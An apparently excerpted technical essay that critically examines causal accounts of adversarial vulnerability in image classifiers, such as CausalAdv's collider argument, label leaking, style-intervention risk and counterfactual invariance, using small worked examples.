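These definitions differ most in whether they depend on the network. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen can specify the permitted set before anyone trains a classifier, and their worst-case risk then measures how badly a given classifier does on it. The adversarial distribution in *CausalAdv* is defined only once there is a network to attack. For any network, though, it stays close to the natural distribution, because each image keeps its label and moves no further than the ball allows.

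The definitions also classify the same change differently. Zhang, Zhang and Li allow rotating a digit, as do Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, but in *CausalAdv* a rotation usually doesn't count as an attack because it changes many pixels by far more than ε. A faint pattern computed from the gradient is the standard attack in *CausalAdv* but falls outside deep CAMA. Cai and colleagues consider perturbing pixels impractical outside the computer, because an attacker rarely has access to the digital image. They also require that a change to a cause carry through to its effects, which *CausalAdv* satisfies because E affects only the network's input.

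All four hold the label constant by construction, because no chain of arrows leads from what the attacker changes to Y. This doesn't guarantee that the label still fits the picture. Qiao and colleagues reuse the *CausalAdv* graph to explain classifiers, and look for a small but visible change that moves a face from "neutral" to "happy", for example. Their graph also has no arrow from the perturbation to Y, yet a successful explanation changes the features that a person would use to name the expression. In an attack, the size of the ball B or the range of permitted manipulations has to keep the label correct, and whether it does depends on how labels arise.

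### The attacker never touches style

In *CausalAdv*, E comes after X, and X comes after C and S. An intervention on E therefore leaves the content and style of every image in the adversarial distribution unchanged. Zhang, Gong and colleagues write that modifying S "is not allowed" because drastic changes of style would be visible.

This doesn't fit well with their opening argument. There they reason that people don't notice the perturbations, and that a change in task-relevant factors would change people's decisions too, so the difference between a natural and an adversarial image must come from style. In the graph, the difference comes from E, which is neither content nor style. They connect the graph back to style by arguing that the attacker exploits a statistical association between style and label, a claim that needs separate examination.

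Because of E's position in the causal graph, making a classifier insensitive to changes of style, whether by training it on recoloured or rotated copies or by adding a penalty, does not by itself protect it against E. It would if each perturbed image were also one that some other style could have produced, as might be the case with a generator flexible enough to reach all nearby pixel values. *CausalAdv* does not assume this. Deep CAMA and the shift model avoid the problem by having the attacker change a cause of the image, but they leave out pixel perturbations that no such cause would produce.

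Qiao and colleagues nevertheless try to keep the perturbation from altering style. They estimate an image's style from the network's internal representation and penalize perturbations that change the estimate. The penalty has a purpose because the network receives only pixels, and a perturbation can change the style inferred from them even though, in the graph, E cannot affect S, the style of the scene.

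### Label information in the perturbation

The arrow from Y to E also means that the attack adds information about the label to the image, because the attacker uses the correct label to choose the change. In the two-pixel example, pixel 2 carries no information before the attack. Afterwards it is −0.5 for every image with the label +1 and 0.5 for every image with the label −1, so pixel 2 alone determines the label. The attack that reduces network A's accuracy to 0% therefore makes the images perfectly classifiable, although no network could exceed 80% accuracy on the originals.

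Kurakin and colleagues found this effect in real training and named it label leaking. They trained an Inception v3 network on images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss for the true label and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. When they tested the network with the same method, its accuracy rose from 76.6% on unperturbed images to 88.7% on images perturbed by 8 out of 255. When both training and testing instead used a step towards the least likely class, which requires no true label, accuracy fell from 77.3% on unperturbed images to 73.4% on perturbed ones.

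A network can benefit from an attack aimed at itself, whereas network B benefited only from attacks on A. This can happen because a one-step attack follows the slope at the original image and ignores what happens further out. Suppose that a network adds 4(z − 8z³) to pixel 1, where z is pixel 2. At z = 0 its slope is the same as network A's, so a one-step attacker makes the same change as before. But the added term is +2 at z = −0.5 and −2 at z = 0.5, the opposite of what the slope predicts, so the network gets every attacked image right. An attacker who checks all permitted values would move pixel 2 the other way and fool the network every time.

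This fits what Kurakin and colleagues report. They found that label leaking disappeared when the attack took many steps, and they believe that one-step methods change images in a simple, predictable way that a network can learn to recognise. The effect also varies between datasets. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000, far fewer than the errors that the perturbations caused.

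A stronger search stops the attacked network from exploiting the label information in the perturbation, but it doesn't remove that information. With the exhaustive attack on the curved network, pixel 2 still reveals the label to anyone who knows the rule. In general, as long as Y is a cause of E, the probability of the label given the perturbed image can differ from its natural counterpart for a reason unrelated to style. The toy example has no style variable. Any argument that treats the difference between these probabilities as evidence about style must first rule out this possibility.

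One remedy is to remove the arrow from the true label to E by using the network's own prediction instead, as Kurakin and colleagues recommend. Qiao and colleagues draw the graph this way, with the predicted label, X and θ as the causes of E. The prediction is computed from X and θ, so the perturbed image depends only on the natural image, the network and random noise. It therefore cannot contain more information about the true label than the natural image does.

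Using the network's predictions makes the attack slightly weaker. In the two-pixel example, an attacker who uses network A's predictions fools it on the 80% of images it had classified correctly, but corrects it on the other 20% by pushing it away from a wrong answer. The attack no longer reveals the true labels, so no network can exceed 80% accuracy on the attacked images, the same limit as on the natural ones.

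## Why style can predict the label once the image is known

In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Causality*, which introduced *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) assume that content and style are independent and that only content affects the label. Under these assumptions, knowing only the lighting in a photograph doesn't help someone predict which animal it shows. They argue that once the image is known, style does help predict the label, and that attackers exploit this link.

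### From the collider to the attack

The argument has four steps:

1. The image has two causes, so it is a collider. Conditioning on it opens the path S → X ← C → Y, which makes style and label dependent.
2. The probability of a label given an image is an average over styles: P(Y | X) = Σₛ P(s | X) · P(Y | X, s). Call P(s | X) the style term and P(Y | X, s) the label term.
3. People don't notice adversarial perturbations, and they would notice a drastic change of style. The style term is therefore nearly the same for natural and attacked images.
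4. The harm must then come from the label term. A network that has fitted the natural association between style and label fails when an attack changes that association.

Their training method accordingly penalises differences between the label terms of natural and attacked images.

An earlier version of the paper also attributes adversarial vulnerability to the label term, but starts from a different assumption. In that version, Zhang, Gong and colleagues assume that an attack hardly changes the distribution of images, P(X). They allow the attack to change style, which the later version does not, so the style term may differ too.

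Published criticism has focused on points other than the four steps. *CausAdv* (2024), a similarly named paper on detecting adversarial examples, objects that the method depends on style features, which are sparse in datasets such as MNIST, and that its graph scales poorly to high-dimensional data. The objections to the four steps follow from the model's own assignments, and a very small example shows most of them.

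### An image that loses information

Suppose that an image is a single number:

- C := 1 or 0, by the toss of a fair coin
- S := 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0, independently of C
- Y := C
- X := C + S

| Content and label | Style | Image | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 45% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 45% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5% |

The images 0 and 2 each have only one possible content, but the image 1 can arise in two ways. If the image is 1, knowing the style makes the label certain, because the label is 1 if S = 0 and 0 if S = 1. Without the style, the label is 1 for nine in ten of these images, since summing over styles gives P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The collider has the effect that Zhang, Gong and colleagues describe, because style alone gives no information about the label but determines it once the image is known to be 1.

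The best classifier predicts 0 for image 0, and 1 for images 1 and 2. It is wrong only on images with content 0 and style 1, which make up 5% of the total, so its accuracy is 95%. Under do(S = 1), the image is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The classifier predicts 1 for both, so it is right half the time.

An attacker who picks the style of each image separately can do more. If the attacker sets S = 1 whenever C = 0, and S = 0 whenever C = 1, every image is 1. The attacked images contain no information about the label, so no classifier can beat 50%, even one trained on them. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) lists several possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable. The simplest, that no robust classifier exists, is true in this example. For perturbations, *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) similarly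 attributes a limit on provable robustness to the overlap between classes, which here is the image 1.

### Which term does the damage

The example confirms that style can become predictive, but the damage comes from a change in the style term, whereas *CausalAdv* attributes it to the label term. Among natural images that read 1, the probability that S = 1 is 0.1, and under do(S = 1) it rises to 1. The label term stays the same because an image that reads 1 and has style 1 still has the label 0.

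This holds beyond the example as long as content and style are independent. The label term then depends only on how common each content is, how the generator makes images and how content determines the label, none of which changes when some styles become more frequent. In this example, even the attacker who picks every style separately does not change the label term, because the image and the style together determine the content. So if an attack works by shifting style, the style term should change, but the published argument holds that term fixed.

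However, the attacker computes the perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation can change the label term. In a footnote, Zhang, Gong and colleagues attribute this to the path S → X → X + E ← E ← Y and acknowledge that the dependence it creates can differ from the natural one.

The last step of the argument works by elimination, but the label term is too broad for that because it contains everything about the label that the style term leaves out. If an attack changes P(Y | X) by the same amount for every style, the label term changes but the association between style and label does not.

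A distribution can change entirely even when every image moves very little. Zhang, Gong and colleagues assume that small perturbations leave probabilities nearly unchanged. They defend this by contrasting attacks with the strong image alterations used in self-supervised learning, but that contrast only concerns how far each image moves. In the two-pixel example of the previous section, no attacked image ever occurred naturally. The natural style term is undefined for an image with natural probability zero, so there is no natural value to compare the attacked one with.

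### What a classifier can do with style

In the example, style 1 occurs equally often with each label, so it doesn't predict the label by itself. It helps only together with the image, because C = X − S. An observer who knows the style can subtract it from the image to get the content, which gives the label. Zhang, Gong and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they also say that a model could use the association to predict the label without any content information. They link this claim to the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that networks learn from non-robust features.

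For the same reason, if style is independent of content, no function of style alone can be a non-robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define it. Their definition requires a feature to correlate with the label on its own. A non-robust feature would have to mix content with style, or style would have to depend on content.

A classifier also has to estimate the style from the pixels. *CausalAdv* computes its estimate of style from the image and noise unrelated to the label, so once the image is known, the estimate adds no information about the label. Training a network to predict the label from this estimate may still be useful, but it doesn't measure the dependence between the label and the true style, which is what the argument is about.

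The dependence also does not by itself make a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations. Suppose again that the images are X = C + S, and that a classifier answers 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it. An attacker who can add or subtract up to 0.4 can turn a 0 into 0.4 and a 1 into 0.6, but neither changes the answer. Accuracy remains 95%, although style and label are dependent given the image. The classifier is vulnerable to whole-unit changes in style, but not to the small perturbations that *CausalAdv* sets out to explain.

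### An image that keeps its content

If only the generator changes, to X := C + 2S, then the images 0, 1, 2 and 3 each correspond to one combination of content and style, and the content is 1 exactly when the image is odd. Once the image is known, style adds no information about the label, even though the path between them is open, as with the desk meter's stronger bulb. A classifier that checks whether the number is odd is right on every natural image, under do(S = 1), and against an attacker who picks each style.

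If content is recoverable, some function r gives C = r(X). The label is Y := h(C, U_Y), where the noise U_Y is independent of content and style. Once the image is known, only U_Y remains uncertain, so P(Y | X, s) = P(Y | X) for every style s that could have produced the image. Averaging over styles therefore changes nothing and can't explain why an attack succeeds. This is true even if content and style are dependent.

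If the image also determines its style, only one style could have produced it, so the sum has only one term and the label term is undefined for every other style. The earlier version of *CausalAdv* compares the label terms for all styles and gives them equal weight, so under such a generator nearly every comparison would involve an image and a style that cannot occur together.

The argument still works if the image determines only the part of the content that matters for the label. For example, a photograph may not show whether a cow is four or five years old, but this makes no difference if the label is "cow".

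An image can lose content without making style informative. If a faulty camera flips C at random but records S separately and accurately, C can't be recovered from the image, and S gives no hint about whether the flip occurred. The collider argument therefore needs a kind of loss where knowing the style would help an observer decode the image. Camera grain probably doesn't cause this kind of loss, but fog might, if knowing how dense the fog was would make an ambiguous shape clear.

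Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, come closest to publishing this objection, though they were concerned with photographs from a new source rather than with attacks. They point out that when several settings of the latent variables could have produced an image, inferring those variables depends on how common each setting is, so the inference changes when the source changes. If only one setting could have produced the image, how common it is doesn't matter. Their examples of ambiguous images are a handwritten digit that could be a 3 or a 5, and Schröder's stairs, a drawing of a staircase that people can see in two ways.

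In a footnote, they apply this to ReLIC, the self-supervised method that treats content and style as independent. They note that content depends on style once the image is known, even if the two are independent beforehand, so the rule for inferring content from an image can't be the same for every distribution of style. That is a change in the style term described above. They don't discuss *CausalAdv*.

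### How much content photographs lose

The collider argument requires lossy images, while much of the theory about content and style assumes that images lose no information. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues assumes an invertible generator, so style can never add information about the label once the image is known. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) also concentrates on an invertible generator, a linear one, though it extends several results to non-invertible generators. A researcher can't use the collider to explain vulnerability and then use these theorems to recover the content, unless the loss occurs only in cases that the theorems exclude.

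Which assumption fits photographs better is partly an empirical question. Ahuja and colleagues call stable features fully informative if the rest of the image adds no information about the label, and partially informative if it does. They think stable features are fully informative in most datasets labelled by people, because a person labels a digit, for example, by its shape and ignores its colour. They make an exception for blurred objects, which a person may use the background to identify. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) likewise assumes in its causal graph that an image contains all the features needed to predict its label.

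If they're right, the collider can account for errors on a minority of ambiguous pictures. It can't account for adversarial examples in general, because attacks also work on clear photographs, such as the one of the robin. The number of ambiguous pictures surely depends on the dataset. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to make out.

The toy dataset in *CausalDiff* is a useful test because we know which numbers are content and which are style. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave each point eight content numbers and eight style numbers, then mixed them with a random matrix to make the image. If the image has at least sixteen values, the mixing almost certainly loses no information, so the image determines the label and style adds nothing. The accuracy of an ordinary two-layer network still fell to 0% when the attacker could change each value by 1.2. With at least sixteen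 values, the collider can't be the cause. However, a change of 1.2 might be large enough to alter the content that the image represents, so part of the drop may reflect a real change of class.

### Other sources of vulnerability

If images usually keep their content, a classifier that relies on style must do so for another reason. Content and style may be dependent, as when cows mostly stand on grass. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* rules out a collider and attributes the link between label and background to an unobserved common cause. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) cites *CausalAdv* for the idea of a spurious correlation. However, it draws a different graph, in which style is a common cause of the image and the network's prediction, so its explanation doesn't need the collider either.

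But if the content can be recovered from the image, the best possible classifier ignores style, however strongly style correlates with the label. A classifier that uses style in that case must therefore be worse than the best one.

#### Learners that miss the best classifier

The images X = C + 2S show how this can happen even if style is independent. Suppose a learner can only choose a cut-off and answer 1 above it. The best cut-off lies between 0 and 1. It misclassifies only the image 2, so its accuracy is 95%, which falls to 50% under do(S = 1). Both accuracies are the same as for X = C + S, but here the image contains enough information for perfect accuracy, and the errors come from restricting the learner to a cut-off. The two cases can't be told apart from these accuracies alone.

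Learners with no such restriction can fail too. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) observe that many explanations of spurious correlations assume the stable features only partially predict the label, so the most accurate classifier must also use the spurious ones. These explanations don't apply when an object's shape determines its label. They divided the MNIST digits into two classes, added a "background colour" that correlated with the class, and reversed the correlation at test time. Test accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation grew, although the digits alone were enough to separate the classes.

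They trace the failure to two imbalances that the correlation produces in the training data, one in the geometry of the training points and the other in the relative sizes of the groups. In their simplified tasks, linear classifiers trained on data with neither imbalance did not rely on the spurious feature.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a classification task in which each example has 300 inputs. One input always equals the label, +1 or −1, so a classifier that used only that input would never be wrong. Another, the shortcut, is ten times the label in 90% of training examples and minus ten times the label in the rest. The other 298 are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on new data in which the shortcut had the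 opposite sign from the label 90% of the time.

Ordinary training can make a linear model rely on the shortcut because it moves towards the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The margin is the model's output multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the answer is correct. Because the shortcut's values are ten times as large, it needs only a tenth of the weight. The shortcut is wrong for about 100 examples, which the model gets right by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that, with a strong enough shortcut and enough noise inputs, the shortcut affects the output more than the perfect input does. They also prove that a linear model with the same margin on every example uses only the perfect input, provided there are more examples than inputs. The same data can therefore produce either classifier, depending on the training objective.

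Their shortcut correlates with the label, unlike the independent style in *CausalAdv*. Their result also concerns a large change in one input, not a faint pattern over many pixels. *Feature Averaging* is closer to adversarial examples in that respect. In its theoretical setting, gradient descent produces a two-class network with almost perfect accuracy on natural data and almost none under attack. The paper also shows that more detailed labels don't guarantee robustness, because a fragile network with perfect natural accuracy still exists. Robustness then depends on which solution training reaches.

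Limited computation can also be an obstacle to robustness. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* proves that in some tasks a modest amount of data is enough to identify a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm in a broad class can find it.

#### Images outside the training data

Even when content is recoverable, two classifiers can agree on natural images and differ on perturbed ones, as networks A and B do. For X = C + 2S, one classifier could round the input to the nearest whole number and check whether the result is odd. Another could always round down before making the same check. Both are right on every natural image. If an attacker subtracts 0.1, the image 1 becomes 0.9, which the second classifier rounds down to 0. Under this perturbation, the second classifier gets every image wrong, while the first gets every image right. The second fails because of how it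 treats inputs that no content and style could have produced, not because it relies on style.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) counts a perturbation as adversarial only if it would not change the answer of a reference classifier, such as a human. It proves that if the reference classifier is as accurate as possible, then minimising a combination of ordinary and adversarial error also yields a classifier with the best possible natural accuracy. The two ways of rounding show that the most accurate classifiers can differ in robustness, so ordinary training may not be enough to find a robust one.

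Zhang, Chen and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation. The encoder in *CausalDiff* learns to separate content from style. When they classified CIFAR-10 photographs directly from the encoder's content, accuracy was 91.99% on natural images and 0.00% under a standard set of strong attacks. They suggest that the encoder models the area just around each natural image imprecisely. The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, that the content still included some style.

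Styles that never occur in training cause a similar difficulty. If S had always been 0, the learner would have seen only the images 0 and 1. Answering 1 for odd numbers and answering 1 for any number above 0 would both fit those images, but the two rules disagree on the image 2. Ahuja and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear classification, no algorithm can guarantee good performance on the new data if the stable features are fully informative and the spurious features can take values outside their training range.

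A more recent explanation attributes the weakness to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) cites five studies from 2025 and 2026 that link superposition to adversarial vulnerability. Such interference could make a network fragile whether or not its images lose content, and however content and style are related.

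## What makes a classifier robust in these models

If a vulnerable classifier relies on style, a robust one should not. The causal models express this idea as four requirements: the classifier has a low loss under the worst permitted change of style, its answer would have been the same had the image's style been different, attacks leave the link between image and label intact, and the prediction is based on inferred content. These requirements are equivalent only under special conditions, and a classifier that gives every image the same answer meets some of them.

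### The worst permitted shift of style

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen judge a classifier by its loss on the worst distribution that changes of style can produce. Their budget ξ limits the average squared size of a shift, relative to the natural variation of style. If F₀ is the training distribution of label, identity and style, the style-intervention risk of a classifier with parameters θ is

L_ξ(θ) = the highest expected loss under any distribution within distance ξ of F₀.

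Letting ξ grow without limit gives L_∞(θ), the risk when style can shift arbitrarily far.

Ordinary training, called the pooled estimator, ignores which images show the same person or object. The alternative adds a penalty, with weight λ, on how much the classifier's output varies among images that share a label and an identity. In the model, label and identity together fix the content, so any variation within such a group comes from style.

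Their first theorem concerns unlimited shifts and a simple classifier, logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixel values and converts the total into a probability. It needs three assumptions:

- Style acts linearly on the image, X := k(C) + W·S, and W has full rank.
- Within each group, every style near zero has a positive probability density.
- As the training set grows, the number of images beyond the first in each group almost certainly reaches at least the number of style variables.

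Under these assumptions, the pooled estimator has infinite L_∞ with probability 1. As the training set grows, the conditional-variance estimator with an infinite penalty weight approaches the lowest L_∞ that any such classifier can have.

The proof starts from the classifier's score, xᵀθ. Shifting style by δ changes the score of every image by δᵀWᵀθ. If Wᵀθ is not zero, shifting style in some direction changes the score, and larger shifts in that direction raise the loss on one of the two classes without limit. If Wᵀθ is zero, style has no effect on the score, and the loss is the same under every shift. Ordinary training makes Wᵀθ exactly zero only if a weighted average of the random training styles equals one particular vector, which has probability zero. The infinite penalty forces the outputs for images in the same group to be equal. Two such images differ by W times their difference in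 style, so θ must be orthogonal to that product. With enough pairs, the differences in style cover every direction, so Wᵀθ must be zero.

Infinite loss is a crude measure, though. A classifier with a tiny weight on brightness has infinite L_∞, just like one that uses only brightness, even if fooling the first takes a brightness no camera could record.

The second theorem concerns small shifts, and requires neither a linear generator nor logistic regression:

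L_ξ(θ) ≈ training loss + √ξ · (average standard deviation of the loss within a group).

If the training loss is 0.30 and its average standard deviation within groups is 0.10, a budget of ξ = 4, which allows shifts of two standard deviations, gives a worst-case loss of about 0.50. Penalising the standard deviation with weight λ = √ξ therefore amounts to training against shifts of size ξ. The theorem assumes that the expected loss changes smoothly when all styles shift together, with a bounded second derivative, and that the variance of style within groups is at most a small number ζ. The result is for unlimited data, and Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen warn that the approximation can fail for larger shifts.

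One step of their proof also needs a different limit on the shift from the one in their definition. The definition limits the average shift over all groups, so the worst distribution puts the shift where it raises the loss most. The formula instead applies when each group has a separate limit. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0 in half the groups and 2 in the others, the formula adds 1·√ξ, but putting all the allowed shift in the sensitive half adds about 1.41·√ξ. The formula is exact to first order only if all groups are equally sensitive or each has its own limit.

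The stated error is also a problem. It is of the order of the larger of ξ and ζ, while the penalty term is at most proportional to √(ξζ), which never exceeds the larger of the two, so the error could be as big as the penalty. This looks repairable, because when style varies little, a shift within the budget is small in absolute terms, and a tighter estimate leaves the penalty as the leading term.

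Neither theorem covers perturbations of the pixels. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen point out that an existing defence, adversarial logit pairing, uses the same penalty if each image is grouped with its attacked copy. They leave its effectiveness open, and studies of it had produced mixed results.

### Counterfactual invariance

A stricter requirement concerns single images. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, call a function f counterfactually invariant if

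f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) with probability 1, for all styles s and s′,

where X(s) is the image that would have arisen with style s and everything else, including the noise, unchanged. The idea came from work on text. For example, the verdict of a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative shouldn't change when someone replaces one actor's name with another.

No dataset of ordinary photographs shows the same occasion with two styles, but invariance has consequences that data can contradict. If style has no effect on the output, any association between them must come from other paths in the graph, such as a common cause. Conditioning on variables that block those paths, without conditioning on effects of style, must then make the output independent of style. The variables to condition on depend on the graph:

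| Model | What invariance implies |
|---|---|
| *CausalAdv* and *CausalDiff* | f(X) is independent of S |
| Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen | f(X) is independent of S, given Y and ID |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | f(X) is independent of S, given C, which nobody observes |

Fawkes and Evans show that this general rule includes the independences derived in earlier work on text classifiers, which found that the right training penalty depends on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. For example, if photographs of people in sunglasses tend to be brighter, a perfect detector finds sunglasses more often in bright pictures, so a penalty on dependence between its output and brightness would penalize it. Among pictures with the same label, its output never varies, so a penalty on dependence within each class would not affect it.

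A classifier's output can be statistically independent of a style variable without being invariant to it. Suppose that a lamp in a scene and a fault in the camera each occur with probability one half, independently, and that the picture has a yellow tint when exactly one of them is present. The output of a classifier that reports the tint is independent of the lamp, because the tint appears half the time whether the lamp is on or off. But switching the lamp changes the classifier's answer for every picture.

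Fawkes and Evans calculate how much such a test can show for one binary style and one binary output. If the output is 0 half the time under both styles, the share of images whose output would stay the same if the style changed could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the output is 0 in 90% of images under both styles, the share is between 80% and 100%, but only because the output is so often 0. They prove that no set of independences on its own gives any lower bound on this share. Among discrete models that satisfy the required independences, those with an invariant output have measure zero, so a model drawn at random would almost surely not have one.

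The grouped images of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen appear to avoid this problem. If label and identity fix the content and the generator has no noise, a classifier whose output never varies within a group is invariant over all the styles that occur in that group. This conclusion depends on the assumptions, which rule out a hidden camera fault but which independence tests can't confirm.

#### Why exact invariance may leave nothing to predict with

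Fawkes and Evans also show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only inputs that style does not affect. This result is a more serious problem for images, because lighting or viewpoint can affect every pixel, and then only constant functions are invariant.

The example X = C + S from the previous section shows how this happens. Content 0 can produce the images 0 and 1, so an invariant classifier must give both the same label. Content 1 can produce the images 1 and 2, so these must also share a label. All three images therefore get the same label, and accuracy is 50%, although an ordinary cut-off reaches 95%.

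When X = C + 2S, a classifier is invariant as long as it gives 0 and 2 the same label and 1 and 3 the same label. Checking whether X is odd meets this condition and is also accurate. Fawkes and Evans use almost the same parity example to show that style can affect an image while leaving some function of it unchanged. So if content can be recovered from the image and predicts the label, a useful invariant classifier exists.

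Such models are the exceptions in their theorem, and exact invariance in them is very fragile. Suppose that one image in a million comes from a faulty camera that produces C + S instead of C + 2S. Invariance for both cameras requires the images 0, 1, 2 and 3 to get the same answer, so only constant classifiers are invariant. But the parity check would give the same answer under either style for all but one image in a million. The theorem rules out exact invariance in most models, but it allows a classifier that is invariant on nearly every image, which an engineer would accept.

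### When low risk and invariance come apart

Changing the distribution of style does not change an invariant classifier's predictions, so its style-intervention risk equals its training loss for every budget ξ. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use this fact in their first proof. The risk can still be high, as it is for a constant classifier, which has the same poor loss under every style distribution.

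In the setting of their first theorem, the converse holds because only classifiers with no weight on style have a finite L_∞. It fails in general, and X = C + S is a counterexample even when the intervention can fix style at either value. Suppose a classifier answers 0 for the image 0, 1 for the image 2, and 1 with probability q for the image 1. Its accuracy is ½ + ½q under do(S = 0) and 1 − ½q under do(S = 1). The lower of the two is highest at q = ½, where both are 75%, so the classifier with the best worst-case accuracy answers 0 or 1 with equal probability for the image 1. This classifier isn't invariant, since for content 0 it always answers 0 when S = 0 but answers at random when S = 1. Its worst-case accuracy is still 25 percentage points higher than that of any invariant classifier.

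The advantage disappears against an attacker who picks the style of every image separately, as in the previous section.

When interventions can only weaken the link between style and label by a limited amount, the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk may ignore content entirely. Suppose the label comes first in the model and the picture shows two marks that are independent given the label. The content mark matches the label in 80% of pictures under every intervention. The style mark matches it in 95% of training pictures, and interventions can lower that figure only to 85%. The classifier that minimises worst-case risk therefore follows the style mark. If interventions could push the style mark's reliability below 80%, the classifier would follow the content mark instead.

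Which of these classifiers is robust depends on whether the assumed limit on the style shift is realistic. If the limit holds in practice, ignoring the style mark lowers accuracy without any benefit. If style can shift further than assumed, a classifier that uses the mark fails in the way the causal account describes.

### Ignoring content as well as style

A classifier that is robust to changes of style can still miss changes of content. For example, a classifier could distinguish horses from cows in photographs by the mane alone. The mane is content, so the classifier's style-intervention risk may be low. But it would still output "horse" if an editor replaced everything except the mane with a cow.

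Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) study this failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* by comparing a classifier with an oracle, a judge of the true class such as a person. The usual adversarial example changes the classifier's answer but not the oracle's. They call an adversarial example invariance-based when the oracle's answer changes while the classifier's answer, or even its full list of class scores, stays the same.

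To find such images, they built a network that loses no information and can run in reverse. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers. The first few are the class scores. The rest, called nuisance variables, aren't used to classify the image. They combined the class scores from one image with the nuisance variables from another and ran the network backwards. For both handwritten digits and photographs with 1,000 possible classes, the resulting pictures looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. For a standard network that can't run in reverse, a gradient search found similar images with approximately equal scores.

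These findings don't depend on a shortage of data. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a reversible network to separate two spheres in 100 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 10. It classified every point correctly, yet they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction. A second classifier, trained on the nuisance variables, did not fail this way. The points therefore contained evidence about their class that training did not push the network to use, because the ordinary loss rewards class scores that predict the label, whether or not they use all the evidence.

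Their remedy is to train the second classifier to predict the label from the nuisance variables, and to train the network to make that prediction fail. They prove that, if the nuisance variables end up with no information about the label, the class scores of attacked images contain as much information about it as the whole image did in training. The proof assumes that the attack adds no label information to the nuisance variables, but an attacker who computes perturbations from the true label can easily violate this assumption. It also assumes that knowing the nuisance variables never makes the class scores more informative. The collider argument relies on a similar combined effect, since style helps predict the label only when the image is also known, but the variables there are causes of the image, while here they are outputs of a network.

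A classifier's output can also be informative about the label even if its predictions are wrong. When the attack from the two-pixel example makes network A wrong on every image, the network's output still determines the label, which is always the opposite.

Without a limit on the size of the change, the two kinds of adversarial example can be the same picture. Suppose a classifier calls a picture of a cow a horse. An attacker could have produced that picture from a correctly classified cow by a change that shouldn't affect the label, or from a correctly classified horse by a change that should. The small ball B separates the two cases by limiting how far the attacker can move from the starting image.

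### Agreement between natural and attacked images

Zhang, Gong and colleagues define their goal through the distributions instead. *CausalAdv* looks for parameters θ that minimise

d( P(Y | X), P_θ(Y | X + E) ) + λ · (average over styles s of d( P(Y | X, s), P_θ(Y | X + E, s) )),

where d measures how different two distributions are. The first part compares the probability of each label for natural and attacked images. The second makes the same comparison for each style and follows from the argument that attacks exploit the link between style and label.

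Neither part contains the classifier's predictions. The classifier's parameters affect the two parts only through the attack, which makes the goal easy to meet for the wrong reason. If a classifier gives every image the same output, no perturbation changes its loss, so leaving the images unchanged is as good an attack as any. The natural and adversarial distributions are then identical, and both parts are zero.

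A classifier can be robust even when an attack changes the distribution of the label given the image. In the two-pixel example, take the network that outputs the sign of pixel 1. Natural values of that pixel are +1 and −1, and the attacker can change them by at most 0.5. The sign therefore never changes, and the network is right on 80% of images before and after the attack. But the attacker lowers pixel 1 when the label is +1 and raises it when the label is −1. A value of 1 becomes 0.5 if the label is +1 and 1.5 if the label is −1, so the attacked image reveals its label with certainty, while the natural image gives only 80% confidence.

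For training, Zhang, Gong and colleagues replace the goal with one that does involve predictions. They ask that the network fit the labels of both natural and attacked images, which gives a sum of four cross-entropy losses, the standard loss for fitting labels:

- the loss of the main classifier on attacked images,
- γ times its loss on natural images,
- λ times the loss of a second classifier, which uses the estimated style, on attacked images,
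- λβ times that second classifier's loss on natural images.

A constant classifier does badly on all four, so the replacement removes the loophole.

If γ and λ are both zero, only the first loss remains, and the method is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. If λ is zero and the first loss compares the network's output with its own prediction for the natural image instead of the label, the method is TRADES, an established variant that trains a network to classify natural images correctly and change its output as little as possible under attack. Zhang, Gong and colleagues take these reductions as a sign that their approach agrees with earlier work. The reductions also mean that the success of adversarial training can't count as evidence for the causal graph, since Mądry and colleagues derived the same loss without mentioning causes. Only the two losses with λ are specific to *CausalAdv*.

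Oddly, those two losses reward the network for making the estimated style predict the label, because the second classifier and the main one share a representation and training improves both. By contrast, Jacobsen and colleagues reward the network for making its nuisance variables useless for predicting the label, and the training loss in *CausalDiff* penalises information that content and style share. If style is supposed to be irrelevant to the label, removing label information from its estimate follows more naturally from the definition. The *CausalAdv* losses may instead teach a larger part of the network to withstand attacks.

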